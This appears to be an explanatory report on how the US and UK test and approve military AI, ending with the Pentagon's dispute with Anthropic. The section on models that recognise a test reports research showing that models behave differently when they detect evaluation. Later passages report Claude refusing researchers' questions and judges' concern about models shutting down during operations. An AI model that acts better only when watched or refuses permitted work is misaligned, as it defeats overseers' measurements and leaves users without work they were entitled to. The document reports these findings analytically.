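The office's guidance on AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (Department of Defense, 2024), took effect on 9 December 2024, though the Pentagon may have revised it since. It covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems that learn from labelled examples, such as the vehicle classifier.

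The manual separates four sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and adjust its settings with the second. They share a third set with the testers so both sides measure the finished model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth set to themselves. It must contain no examples from the other sets, represent real operations, and include conditions the training data did not cover.

Of the manual's proposals, this fourth set best addresses the evaluator's letter. If the testers included pictures of snow, a model trained only on summer pictures would have to handle snow to pass, and the company could not train on those particular pictures beforehand. The manual also suggests measuring how closely the test data match the place where troops will use the system. If the weather differed greatly, the evaluator could cite that measurement.

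The requirements also cover users and later changes to the system. Testers should find out whether users can predict what the system will do and recognise when it is going wrong. The programme manager must give testers access to the training data and technical details of the model, and set out which changes after fielding will trigger new tests. Testers should support ways to detect changes in incoming data and to return to an earlier version of the model.

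The independence is incomplete because the programme manager helps to set up a "trusted agent" to develop and maintain the test data. A manager who wanted an easy test might favour an agent who would choose easy pictures. However, the service's test command also helps to choose the agent and identify the test data, so the manager would not have full control.

A larger gap is that the manual does not apply to generative AI, which produces text or images, or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It therefore does not cover a chatbot that suggests courses of action to a commander, or a drone that learned its tactics in a simulator. The office planned to add generative AI and reinforcement learning when methods for testing them had matured. That was defensible in 2024, since a manual full of unproven methods might give false confidence. The manual does tell testers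 to plan for "hallucinations", which it defines as nonsensical or unfaithful generated content, even though it excludes generative AI.

### A separate route for software

A year after the manual took effect, Congress created a route on which the office can no longer insist on approving a plan first. Section 218 of the defence act for 2026, signed on 18 December 2025, made this change. The September 2026 version of PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* reproduces the text.

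For programmes on this route, the service collects data continuously and follows a single strategy for developmental and operational tests. These programmes need not carry out initial operational testing as a separate event. The director can see all the raw data, assess whether the strategy is good enough, point out its weaknesses and report them to Congress, but cannot demand a particular test plan or require approval before testing begins.

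The route covers any programme that the defence secretary designates under guidance that was due by 16 June 2026. As worded, the section also covers defence programmes "relating to software and covered hardware" that began on or after the date of the act. War on the Rocks reads it more narrowly, as opening the route to certain software programmes without guaranteeing them access. On the broader reading, most new military AI software would probably qualify.

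A good argument for the change is that a single large test before full production suits a tank better than a model that its developers retrain every few weeks. Continuous data might also reveal a problem that the large test missed. Under the new route, the office could notice that six months of data included no snow and warn the secretary and Congress, whereas the director could previously have refused to let the test start unless it included snow. Congress may revise the route again, since a Senate defence bill listed by Bill Sponsor contains a section on "improving" it.

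### The cuts of May 2025

The director needs staff to read the data. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth signed the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), which limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. It also ended contractor support within seven days and put all the senior civilian leaders on leave. Carroll Quade, until then the Navy's deputy for testing, took over the director's duties. According to the memo, these changes would save more than $300 million a year.

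The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the results in June 2026. Authorised civilian posts in the table in its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) total 89 for May 2025, 30 for June 2025 and 45 for January 2026. Military Times and the lawmakers' letter also cite GAO but give 126 authorised posts before the cuts, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that 106 of those were filled. None of these sources explains the difference. The initial cut was about two-thirds based on GAO's table, or about three-quarters if the office started with 126 posts.

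Staffing has recovered unevenly. The cuts reduced cyber testing from 10 posts to 5, but it had 9 by January 2026. Land warfare fell from 19 posts to 4 and had recovered only to 5 by then. According to Military Times, the office also lost the directorate that handled emerging technologies, strategy and policy.

The number of programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The staff cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. The office decided that others no longer needed oversight, and it is hard to know whether it would have decided the same with its old staff.

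The shorter list did not fully make up for the smaller staff. Based on GAO's table, there were about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts, nearly six in June 2025 and just under four in January 2026. These averages include administrative staff, so the people assessing weapons each had more than the average. They told GAO they were covering more programmes, subjects outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

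Coverage is thinnest among programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and new equipment. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Some of the office's staff worry that the services could choose this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests, but they did not identify a programme that had done so. GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case.

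The number of AI programmes affected does not appear to be public. GAO's table sorts the office's posts by type of warfare and gives only yearly totals for its oversight list. The Pentagon has more than 300 military AI projects, while the list has 173 programmes of every kind, so the office probably does not oversee most of those projects by name. Some, such as a targeting system on an aircraft, may be part of a larger programme that it does oversee. An evaluator would have to ask the office whether it was overseeing a particular system.

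The law already required the director to have enough staff but did not set a number. In the 2026 defence act, Congress also required the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. The lawmakers wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement.

### The missing annual reports

By 31 July 2026, all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. The 12 August letter from Senator Warren's office asked Hegseth what analysis supported the decision and when the reports would return. The Pentagon does not appear to have given a public reason. Security is a possible one, although these versions contained no classified information.

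The lawmakers argue that Congress always intended the public to have the reports. If the director sends Congress a restricted report, the statute requires a second version that is unclassified and has no controls on who may see it. Congress tightened that wording in 2022, after an earlier dispute about restricted reports. The statute is less explicit than the lawmakers about public access, since it does not require anyone to post the second version online, but it does not prevent a committee from publishing its own copy.

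An evaluator working on a new drone could have searched the old reports for similar systems that failed in snow. Copies probably survive in archives but are harder to find. A programme manager can more easily dismiss a warning if nobody can point to an earlier case.

### Does independent testing delay weapons?

In his memo, Hegseth argued that the office had taken on functions that were redundant or not required by law, and that these affected the Pentagon's ability to deploy weapons quickly. The services have their own test commands, and a second review of the same plan takes time. GAO acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. In a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times, Hegseth said he meant to accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk in operations.

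Duplication can also be useful. The service's test command and the operational test office look at the same trial, but only the office is outside the service that wants the weapon. Closing the office would save money and lose little if its review always agreed with the service's, but the second review would be worth paying for if it sometimes found a serious fault that the service had missed or played down. According to the lawmakers, the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the cuts by May 2026, so outsiders cannot check which functions it considered redundant.

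The older evidence on delay mostly favours the office. In 2011 the office and the Pentagon's acquisition staff studied delayed programmes and found that problems with the weapons themselves, including faults exposed by tests, caused far more delay than problems in carrying out the tests. That finding calls for some caution because the office was helping to judge its own effect. But GAO, which had no such stake, found in a 2015 review that the office had few significant disputes with the services and that its oversight led to only limited increases in cost and schedule.

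These studies separate delays caused by the test office from delays caused by faults that testing finds, though a programme manager may experience both as the same thing. The office causes the delay if the Army waits three months for it to sign a test plan. If the drone attacks a friendly truck during a test and engineers spend three months retraining it, the delay comes from the fault, and without the test the drone would have reached soldiers with that fault.

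Both studies are more than ten years old and predate the present rush to buy AI. GAO published a review of Pentagon test policies in December 2025, but it compared the policies with good practice and did not measure what delays programmes. It found that the policies for the main buying routes largely failed to bring testers in early. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. When testers arrive late, they find faults at a stage when fixing them takes longer, and testing gets blamed for the delay.

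The oversight list includes the largest and most complicated weapons, which tend to be late anyway, so comparing programmes on the list with those off it would not settle the matter. The 92 programmes removed from the list in 2025 might offer a better comparison, but only if those that had finished or been cancelled were excluded. A fair study would also have to count the faults that troops found later, and it is too soon to do that for most of those programmes.

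Hegseth's case is stronger for software than it would have been for the Bradley. Engineers can send a retrained model to drones already in the field, but they cannot easily move a vehicle's fuel tank. Finding a fault late therefore matters less, provided that retraining fixes it and somebody notices it before the drone hits a friendly truck. If the drone needs a different camera to detect vehicles under snow, the Army will have to replace or modify every drone it has bought.

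## Who must act on a safety concern in a British programme?

Britain's military AI rules would cover the evaluator's classifier even if it only labelled photographs for analysts. The rules apply to nearly all defence AI, including personnel software, and list object recognition for surveillance as an example. The American senior review covers weapons, so it would not apply to a classifier that only labelled photographs.

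These rules are in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). The first part, made public as the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), tells project teams how to apply five ethical principles from the ministry's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). The ministry issued this version in November 2024 and promised a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026. Anyone relying on the 2024 rules should check for a newer edition.

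A cover note describes JSP 936 as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A team that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. An evaluator who reports a breach may therefore be given a plan to comply while the project continues.

### Who approves the risk

Every team must carry out an ethical risk assessment at the start of a project and again when a material change alters the risk. The five ethical principles include reliability and the prevention of unintended harm, so a classifier that fails in snow is an ethical risk as well as a technical one. The team rates the risk by its likelihood and impact, and the rating determines who must approve the project.

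| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The budget-holding organisation, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |
| Major | A defence-level body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Severe or critical | The second permanent secretary, a very senior civil servant in the ministry, or exceptionally a minister |

In principle, software that labels photographs could therefore reach a minister. But the public text does not define "moderate" or "major". The method for scoring risks is in Part 2, which is unavailable to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page on a military ethics website. An outsider who thought a team had rated its classifier's risk too low would have no published definition to cite.

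The ministry gives special attention to AI that produces "kinetic effects", such as a weapon's strike, and to AI with novel or contentious uses. Teams must refer these projects to the ministry's AI policy unit "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". It is unclear whether that condition covers weapons or only the other projects mentioned in the same sentence. If it covers weapons, the Army might not have to refer an attack drone that its team rated as a moderate risk.

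### How safeguards affect the rating

The Ministry of Defence bases the approval level on residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, so a team's confidence in its own safeguards helps decide who reviews its work.

Suppose the classifier misses 20% of vehicles in snow. The team plans to have analysts check the classifier's output and expects them to find nine in ten of the missed vehicles, which would leave 2% undetected. The team therefore rates the risk as moderate, and the decision stays in the Army. But if the analysts open only the pictures in which the classifier has found something, they will find few of the vehicles it missed, and the true figure will be close to 20%. Because the team underestimated the risk, the case never reached a defence-level committee that might have spotted the mistake.

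Residual risk is still worth using because almost any weapon could kill the wrong people if it had no safeguards. Rating weapons by their risk before safeguards would therefore send nearly all of them to ministers, who would then have the same trouble as NASA's managers, with thousands of hazards on their list. A better remedy might be to have somebody outside the team test a safeguard before the team can use it to lower a rating.

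JSP 936 recommends, but does not require, that large projects and those with significant ethical risk have an ethics manager and an independent way of checking the ethics work (the document uses "should" for recommended practice and "must" for compulsory requirements). The ethics manager can also be the project's safety or quality manager, if that person is competent and independent enough.

The early stages depend heavily on the team's own judgement. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) describe a toolkit in which the team first assesses the project using a template of five questions. If the project scores medium or higher, the team should then consult specialists. An evaluator who disagrees with a low score needs to object early, because a low score makes it less likely that a specialist will see the project.

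### Permission to speak

JSP 936 requires defence organisations to create a culture in which people "regardless of rank/grade" feel safe to discuss potential problems with an AI system and take part in the ethical risk assessment. The American directive on autonomous weapons has no such rule. A junior tester could cite the British rule to ask for a place in the discussion.

The tester might still not get an answer. The public text names no one who must receive a concern, sets no deadline and does not require a reply with reasons. For reporting ethical concerns, the ministry refers readers to another policy, whose title it replaces with "[extant internal policy]". That policy may require an answer, and ministry staff can presumably look it up, but an engineer at the company that built the classifier might have to ask a ministry contact for a copy.

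### Responsible AI Senior Officers

Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations that have done so, including the Army, the RAF and the Defence Safety Authority. The officer must make sure suitable checks are in place for all the organisation's AI projects. The senior responsible owner, who is accountable for delivering a project, must tell the officer about any project that is medium or high risk. Each organisation's executive board sends the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, which it must support with auditable evidence.

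According to the ministry, these officers do not develop, test or certify AI and are not responsible for assuring individual systems, though an evaluator could easily mistake one for an independent reviewer. Most risks stay at the local level, and senior responsible owners escalate the more significant ones. The officer might therefore send an evaluator's letter back to the senior responsible owner, who has a delivery date to meet.

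The officer has more influence when one organisation transfers a system to another. If a development organisation passes the classifier to the Army, the Army's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. This gives the evaluator another chance to raise the missing winter pictures, with someone who did not commission the summer test.

The 2025 report summarises what the organisations wrote about themselves. It describes their work on responsible AI as at a "formative stage" and names the supply of suitably qualified people as the biggest challenge. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. A briefing paper from Imperial College London similarly found that some British defence and security bodies had adopted AI assurance early, while others were only starting.

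The ministry concludes from the statements that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity. That may be so, but the report does not give the number of projects assessed, concerns raised, cases sent to ministers or systems halted. Without these figures, a reader cannot tell whether an organisation with no reported problems has safe systems or has not checked them.

According to the report, some organisations have working-level responsible AI officers, who report incidents and have a clear route to the senior officer. This arrangement could help an evaluator directly. The ministry also promises to reinforce its existing routes for ethical, legal and safety concerns so that staff can use them "with confidence", but in October 2025 this was still a plan.

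Later guidance has more practical detail. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* summarises a handbook from the Defence AI Centre, which gives the ministry's teams technical advice on AI. The handbook maps the escalation routes between development teams, senior responsible owners and Responsible AI Senior Officers. It also has templates for "model cards", short documents that record a model's purpose, performance and limitations. An evaluator could ask the team to write "not tested on winter pictures" on the classifier's card, so that prospective users would know. The handbook's material on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

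### When work must stop

Under the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, development or deployment must stop safely if the ethical risks are unacceptable, such as when significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening, or there is a catastrophic risk. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, the unit must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

The rule does not name the official who decides that a risk has become unacceptable, so an evaluator can cite it but may struggle to find someone to apply it. The rule is also easier to apply to visible harm. If an evaluator worries in September about how the classifier will perform in snow, the harm is neither present nor imminent, and by January the classifier may be missing vehicles without anyone noticing.

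The evaluator would probably have a stronger case under the rules on testing. A team must define the conditions in which its AI will operate and show that the AI works across all of them, including at the boundaries and in realistic edge cases. If those conditions include a northern winter, testing only on summer pictures does not comply. The evaluator would only have to show that the work is missing, as under the American safety standard.

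The team could respond by leaving winter out of the stated conditions. But the team must also show that the classifier behaves safely when given pictures taken outside those conditions, and somebody must monitor the environment once the classifier is in use. When snow came, the unit would have to stop using the classifier or ask for a new approval.

Where AI replaces human work, JSP 936 lets a team answer a safety concern by arguing that the AI is no riskier than the people it replaces. Human analysts also miss vehicles under snow, so a classifier that gets worse in winter might still be an improvement. The team would need winter results for both the analysts and the classifier to show this.

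### Duty holders and safety regulators

JSP 936 adds to an older safety system, much of which dates from the Nimrod inquiry. The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010, after Haddon-Cave called for an independent regulator of military airworthiness. In 2015 the authority became part of a new Defence Safety Authority, which also regulates other hazardous military activities and investigates accidents. The account below describes the system as it stood in the early 2020s. An evaluator should check the current regulations, particularly because the ministry has since reorganised.

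A duty holder is a named person, usually a commander, who is personally responsible for the risk to life from an activity. Duty holders must be satisfied that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. If they aren't, they must stop the activity or refer the risk to a more senior duty holder. Their personal responsibility gives them a strong reason to listen to a tester, although they also command the people who want the equipment.

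The regulators are further from the programme. They write the safety rules, inspect the organisations that must follow them, and can issue notices requiring improvements or prohibiting an activity. Of the British bodies described here, they come closest to having an independent power to stop an activity. Boscombe Down had no comparable power when it objected to the Chinook's software.

Military aircraft also go through independent technical evaluation, in which specialists from outside the project team examine the evidence that an aircraft is safe. Boscombe Down did much the same job in 1993, and modern evaluators likewise give advice that others can reject. Their advice is useful only if they examine the evidence themselves, which QinetiQ failed to do for the Nimrod.

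The Ministry of Defence says that existing software governance roles stay the same when a system contains AI. Teams must carry out a hazard analysis that covers failures in the training data. The evaluator's letter should be part of that analysis. Teams must also report any new hazards to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system, and include safety risks from the AI in the relevant safety case.

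The safety regulators might nevertheless have little interest in software that labels photographs. An aviation regulator wants to know whether the camera drone could crash into somebody. If the classifier runs on an office computer and never steers the drone, a mislabelled truck does not make the flight more dangerous. With the attack drone, however, a wrong label could directly cause deaths.

### The ethics advisory panel

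The ministry created its AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021 to scrutinise and challenge its AI policies. Members come from defence, industry, universities and civil society, and some are critics of military AI. The panel was closely involved in writing the ethical principles and has discussed real projects. It advises on policy but has no power to approve or halt a system. Its published role does not include hearing complaints from individual evaluators.

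The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) record that participants at a meeting in May warned against letting ethical risk assessments become a "tick-box exercise". They also questioned whether it was right to give up robustness and reliability for speed in urgent purchases. The minutes do not record who made each point or whether the ministry acted on it.

In December 2023, a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons recommended that the panel have a wider remit and work more openly. The ministry now routinely publishes the minutes. In May 2024 it also planned to collect details of members' conflicts of interest, which matters because one member works for BAE Systems, a major supplier.

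Panel members have complained that they do not meet often enough. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record a meeting on 3 December, the first since February. The ministry's chief scientific adviser was standing in as chair, and the ministry had not confirmed who would chair the panel in future. On that timetable, the classifier could have gone through its summer tests and autumn approval between two meetings. More frequent meetings would help the panel advise on policy, but even monthly meetings would not allow it to review every project.

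### The rapid delivery taskforce

In June 2026 the government launched a taskforce to get AI to the armed forces faster. It reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, Sir Richard Knighton. In his *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (2026), he argued that the side that adopts technology faster will win. Ethics panel members had made a related point the previous December, when they asked the ministry to consider the ethical risks of not using AI.

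The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* says the taskforce has exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls" but will work within strict policies and assurance processes. It does not list the exemptions. They could affect safety reviews, because JSP 936 suggests the committee that approves investments as one of the bodies that could oversee major ethical risks. If the taskforce can bypass that committee, someone else needs to review those risks, and an evaluator on a taskforce project should ask who that is.

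The same announcement promised an AI Expert Advisory Group of technical, ethical and operational experts to build on the ethics panel. Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister by late August, so the plan may have changed. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) urges the new government to invest in safeguards such as mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use AI. JSP 936 already formally requires testing, but outsiders cannot currently see whether teams comply, so openness may be the more useful demand.

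### Where the two systems might disagree

Suppose the evaluator writes in September, before anyone has approved the classifier, and the letter is considered under both systems. Neither the public part of JSP 936 nor the general duty to manage risk guarantees the evaluator a reasoned reply by a set date.

| Who considers it | Must they answer the evaluator? | Can they stop the system? |
|---|---|---|
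| Senior responsible owner | Not under the public text | Yes, within the project |
| Responsible AI Senior Officer | Not under the public text | The public text gives no explicit veto |
| Second permanent secretary or minister | Not under the public text | Yes, if the case reaches them |
| Duty holder | Must manage the risk, which may not involve a reply | Yes, for activities they are responsible for |
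| Safety regulator | Depends on its current reporting rules | Yes, if the activity is within its remit |
| Independent technical evaluator | Depends on the contract or task | No |
| Ethics advisory panel | No | No |

For the version that labels photographs, the AI rules would probably be the stricter of the two. The evaluator could point out that the test did not cover the stated operating conditions, and the project would have to run a winter test or exclude winter. The safety regulators could fairly reply that the aircraft was safe and the labels were outside their remit. The programme manager might then tell the approver that "safety" had raised no objection. That would be true, but the approver might wrongly conclude that somebody had tested the classifier in snow.

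For the attack drone, the safety system might be stricter than the ethical approval process. The project team could rate the ethical risk as moderate because it assumes an operator would call off a wrong attack in time, and the Army could give its approval. A duty holder whose soldiers drive the friendly trucks might want evidence that operators can react that fast. Without it, the duty holder could refuse to let the drone fly near the trucks, despite the ethical approval.

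Under JSP 936, teams should use it alongside the ministry's other software policies and settle any discrepancies in a way that does not undermine confidence in the AI. The public text does not name an official to settle them. If the duty holder and the project's senior responsible owner disagreed about the drone, they would have to take the dispute up their separate reporting chains until it reached somebody with authority over both.

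## Who checks concerns about a commercial AI model?

In the earlier examples, one programme paid a company to build a classifier for one job. The armed forces now also buy general-purpose models. A company trains a large language model for millions of customers, and the armed forces use it for work that the company may never have tested.

Suppose the Army connects one of these models to its drone reports and asks every morning how many enemy vehicles are near each village. An evaluator notices that the model sometimes gives a number even when no drone has flown over a village. To find out how often this happens, the evaluator needs the Army's drone reports, which are classified. To find out why, somebody needs the training records, which belong to the company.

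### What each side can see

A lawsuit has produced an unusually detailed public account of this division. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sued the Pentagon in March 2026. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work.

| Evidence about Claude Gov | Who has it |
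|---|---|
| How Anthropic trained the model | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's own safety tests | Anthropic |
| Tests before each new version goes into use | The Pentagon and cloud companies |
| What military users ask the model | The government side, not Anthropic |
| Risk scores for users' prompts | The government side, not Anthropic |

Anthropic's commercial models have safeguards that detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The scores might help a military evaluator if someone in the government reads them.

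Once a model is in use, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. The model also does not change by itself, so improving it means replacing it with a new one. Before the replacement, the Pentagon and the cloud companies test the new model with prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of people and other models. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

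A military evaluator could therefore measure how often the model reports vehicles that aren't there but might not be able to trace the cause. An evaluator at Anthropic might find the cause without learning that the Army was using the model to count vehicles. This account is based largely on Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut. Anthropic had an interest in showing that it had little access and that the Pentagon tested thoroughly.

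Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, have a much lower opinion of the Pentagon's testing. They write that the Pentagon relies on suppliers' benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and has no independent way to measure accuracy on the scale it needs. Their article is an opinion piece, and Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety. Both accounts may be right, since the Pentagon could test each model's behaviour and still depend on its supplier for most accuracy figures.

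Benchmarks cannot settle the evaluator's question. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. When the questions were about things that did not exist, some models invented answers up to 94% of the time. A model given the Army's reports might do much better, or it might do worse when a report is missing, so somebody would have to test it on real reports.

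The most recent public accuracy figures that Kane and Chaudhry found for Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, are from 2024. Maven identified 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures measure image recognition, not a language model's performance. During the 2026 war with Iran, the military used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many people could have worked on the targets in parallel, so each target may have received more than 86 seconds of attention. No public record shows how many of the identifications were correct.

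According to Kane and Chaudhry, Congress used the defence act for 2026 to authorise a testing sandbox, a cross-functional team to evaluate AI and a subcommittee to assign responsibility for overseeing it. Of the three, the evaluation team comes closest to a body that would assess commercial models. By 18 August 2026 the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three and set up none of them.

Kane and Chaudhry say the work has fallen for now to the Pentagon's Responsible AI office, which began building clearer testing processes in the spring but then lost staff. The operational test office could help, but its AI manual excludes generative models. An evaluator who doubts the vehicle counts might find no office outside the programme with both the responsibility and the staff to check them.

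### A model that recognises a test

Language models can sometimes detect when they are being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use and asked them to identify which were tests. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that models were less likely to break rules covertly when their written reasoning showed awareness of being tested. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness caused some of the difference. The tasks were artificial, and none involved counting vehicles.

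Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Army's model makes up a vehicle count in 5% of real cases with a missing report, but in only 1% of cases it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the testers will measure a rate of 1.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5%). The true rate of 5% is nearly three times as high, and running more tests of the same kind would make everyone more confident in the wrong figure.

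Military evaluators can make their tests harder for the model to detect by using real prompts and reports, which the company does not have. The company can examine the model's internal activity for signs that it has detected a test, which military evaluators usually cannot do. A good check would need both, so the two groups would have to work together on material that each normally keeps from the other.

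### Thirty days and "any lawful use"

Hegseth issued the Pentagon's AI strategy on 9 January 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes its instruction to put an "any lawful use" provision in "any DoW [Department of War] contract through which AI services are procured". Under that provision, a supplier can't forbid a use that the law allows.

Kane and Chaudhry describe two other parts of the strategy. The Pentagon must adopt leading models within 30 days of their release, and a new Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements on testing, contracting and hiring. The board could not waive the laws on operational testing, but it might be able to waive a manual or standard that the Pentagon wrote for itself.

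A 30-day deadline is more reasonable for a language model than for an aircraft. Testers can put thousands of questions to a model in a day, and the company would have replaced the model before a year-long review ended. Preparing the questions takes longer. For the vehicle counts, analysts would have to assemble old drone reports, remove some of them and work out the right answer in each case. If they kept that test set, they could run it on every new model within the 30 days, but somebody has to pay for the test set before the first deadline.

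On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on its classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, complained in a letter to Hegseth that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the contracts except that they allowed all "lawful operational use". She asked for the full terms and for details of any tests comparing the accuracy of different companies' models for a given job. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model publicly.

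As evidence of success, the Pentagon's announcement said that more than 1.3 million of its staff had used its AI platform and written tens of millions of prompts. Those figures show that people find the tools convenient, but not whether the vehicle counts are correct.

Having eight suppliers could help evaluators. If two models produce different counts from the same reports, at least one is wrong, and a person can review the case. But models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears, as it was for reviewers who had all read the same summary.

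### Security objections have a stronger route

Before software can run on a military network, an authorising official must accept the security risk. This gives the official something close to the power to block the software. In September 2025, one such official used the position to object to an Army prototype.

The prototype was Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, which brings a division's data and applications together on one platform. Anduril led the companies building it, and Palantir was one of its partners. Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer and an authorising official, rated the early version "very high risk" in a memo dated 5 September. He wrote that the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Some of the applications had not gone through the Army's security checks, and one had 25 serious flaws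 in its code.

The project team had to respond because it needed authorisation to keep using the system. When the memo reached the press in October, Army officials said they had already mitigated the problems, and Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot. That is plausible, since such reviews are meant to find flaws in prototypes. However, both assurances came from people with a stake in the system, and outsiders had no published retest to check them against.

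The evaluator in the invented-vehicles case could not easily use this route. Kane and Chaudhry point out that security accreditation is meant to check whether software would endanger the network, while a capability evaluation is meant to check whether it does what the supplier claims. A wrong vehicle count does not endanger the network. Kane and Chaudhry propose speeding up accreditation, which can take 12 to 18 months, but keeping the capability evaluation as a separate check that nobody can relax.

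### How Anthropic's objection became a dispute

The Anthropic case began with the company's doubts about what its model, Claude, could safely do. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for general staff, and told Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

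Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the restrictions in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He said Anthropic had based them on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and was not second-guessing how the military ran its operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A failure rate for Claude in an autonomous weapon would have made the warning easier to check, but the court's summary of the emails does not include one.

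Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

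Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The formal determination followed on 3 March. In a four-page supporting memo, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, and that the company had become increasingly hostile in the press. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about new contract language and said, "I think we are very close here."

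One of Michael's complaints was that an Anthropic executive, in a comment to a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The comment may have been a safety concern, but nobody seems to have recorded whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, thought the operation might be illegal or meant something else. Within weeks, the comment was part of a case for treating the company as a threat. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

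### One set of facts, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also found that the designation did not fit section 3252 of Title 10, which covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

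In Washington, the federal appeals court voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, might manipulate a system. The majority held that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not access the model afterwards. It also found that Anthropic was excluded because it had refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

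Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This appears to be a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to Lin's order, the agency was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

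Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority also cited Anthropic's ability to send updates. The government, however, had abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov once it was in use. An update would be a new model, which the Pentagon could test before accepting. Testing would reduce the risk that worried the judges but might miss some unwanted refusals, for the same reasons that it might miss some invented vehicles.

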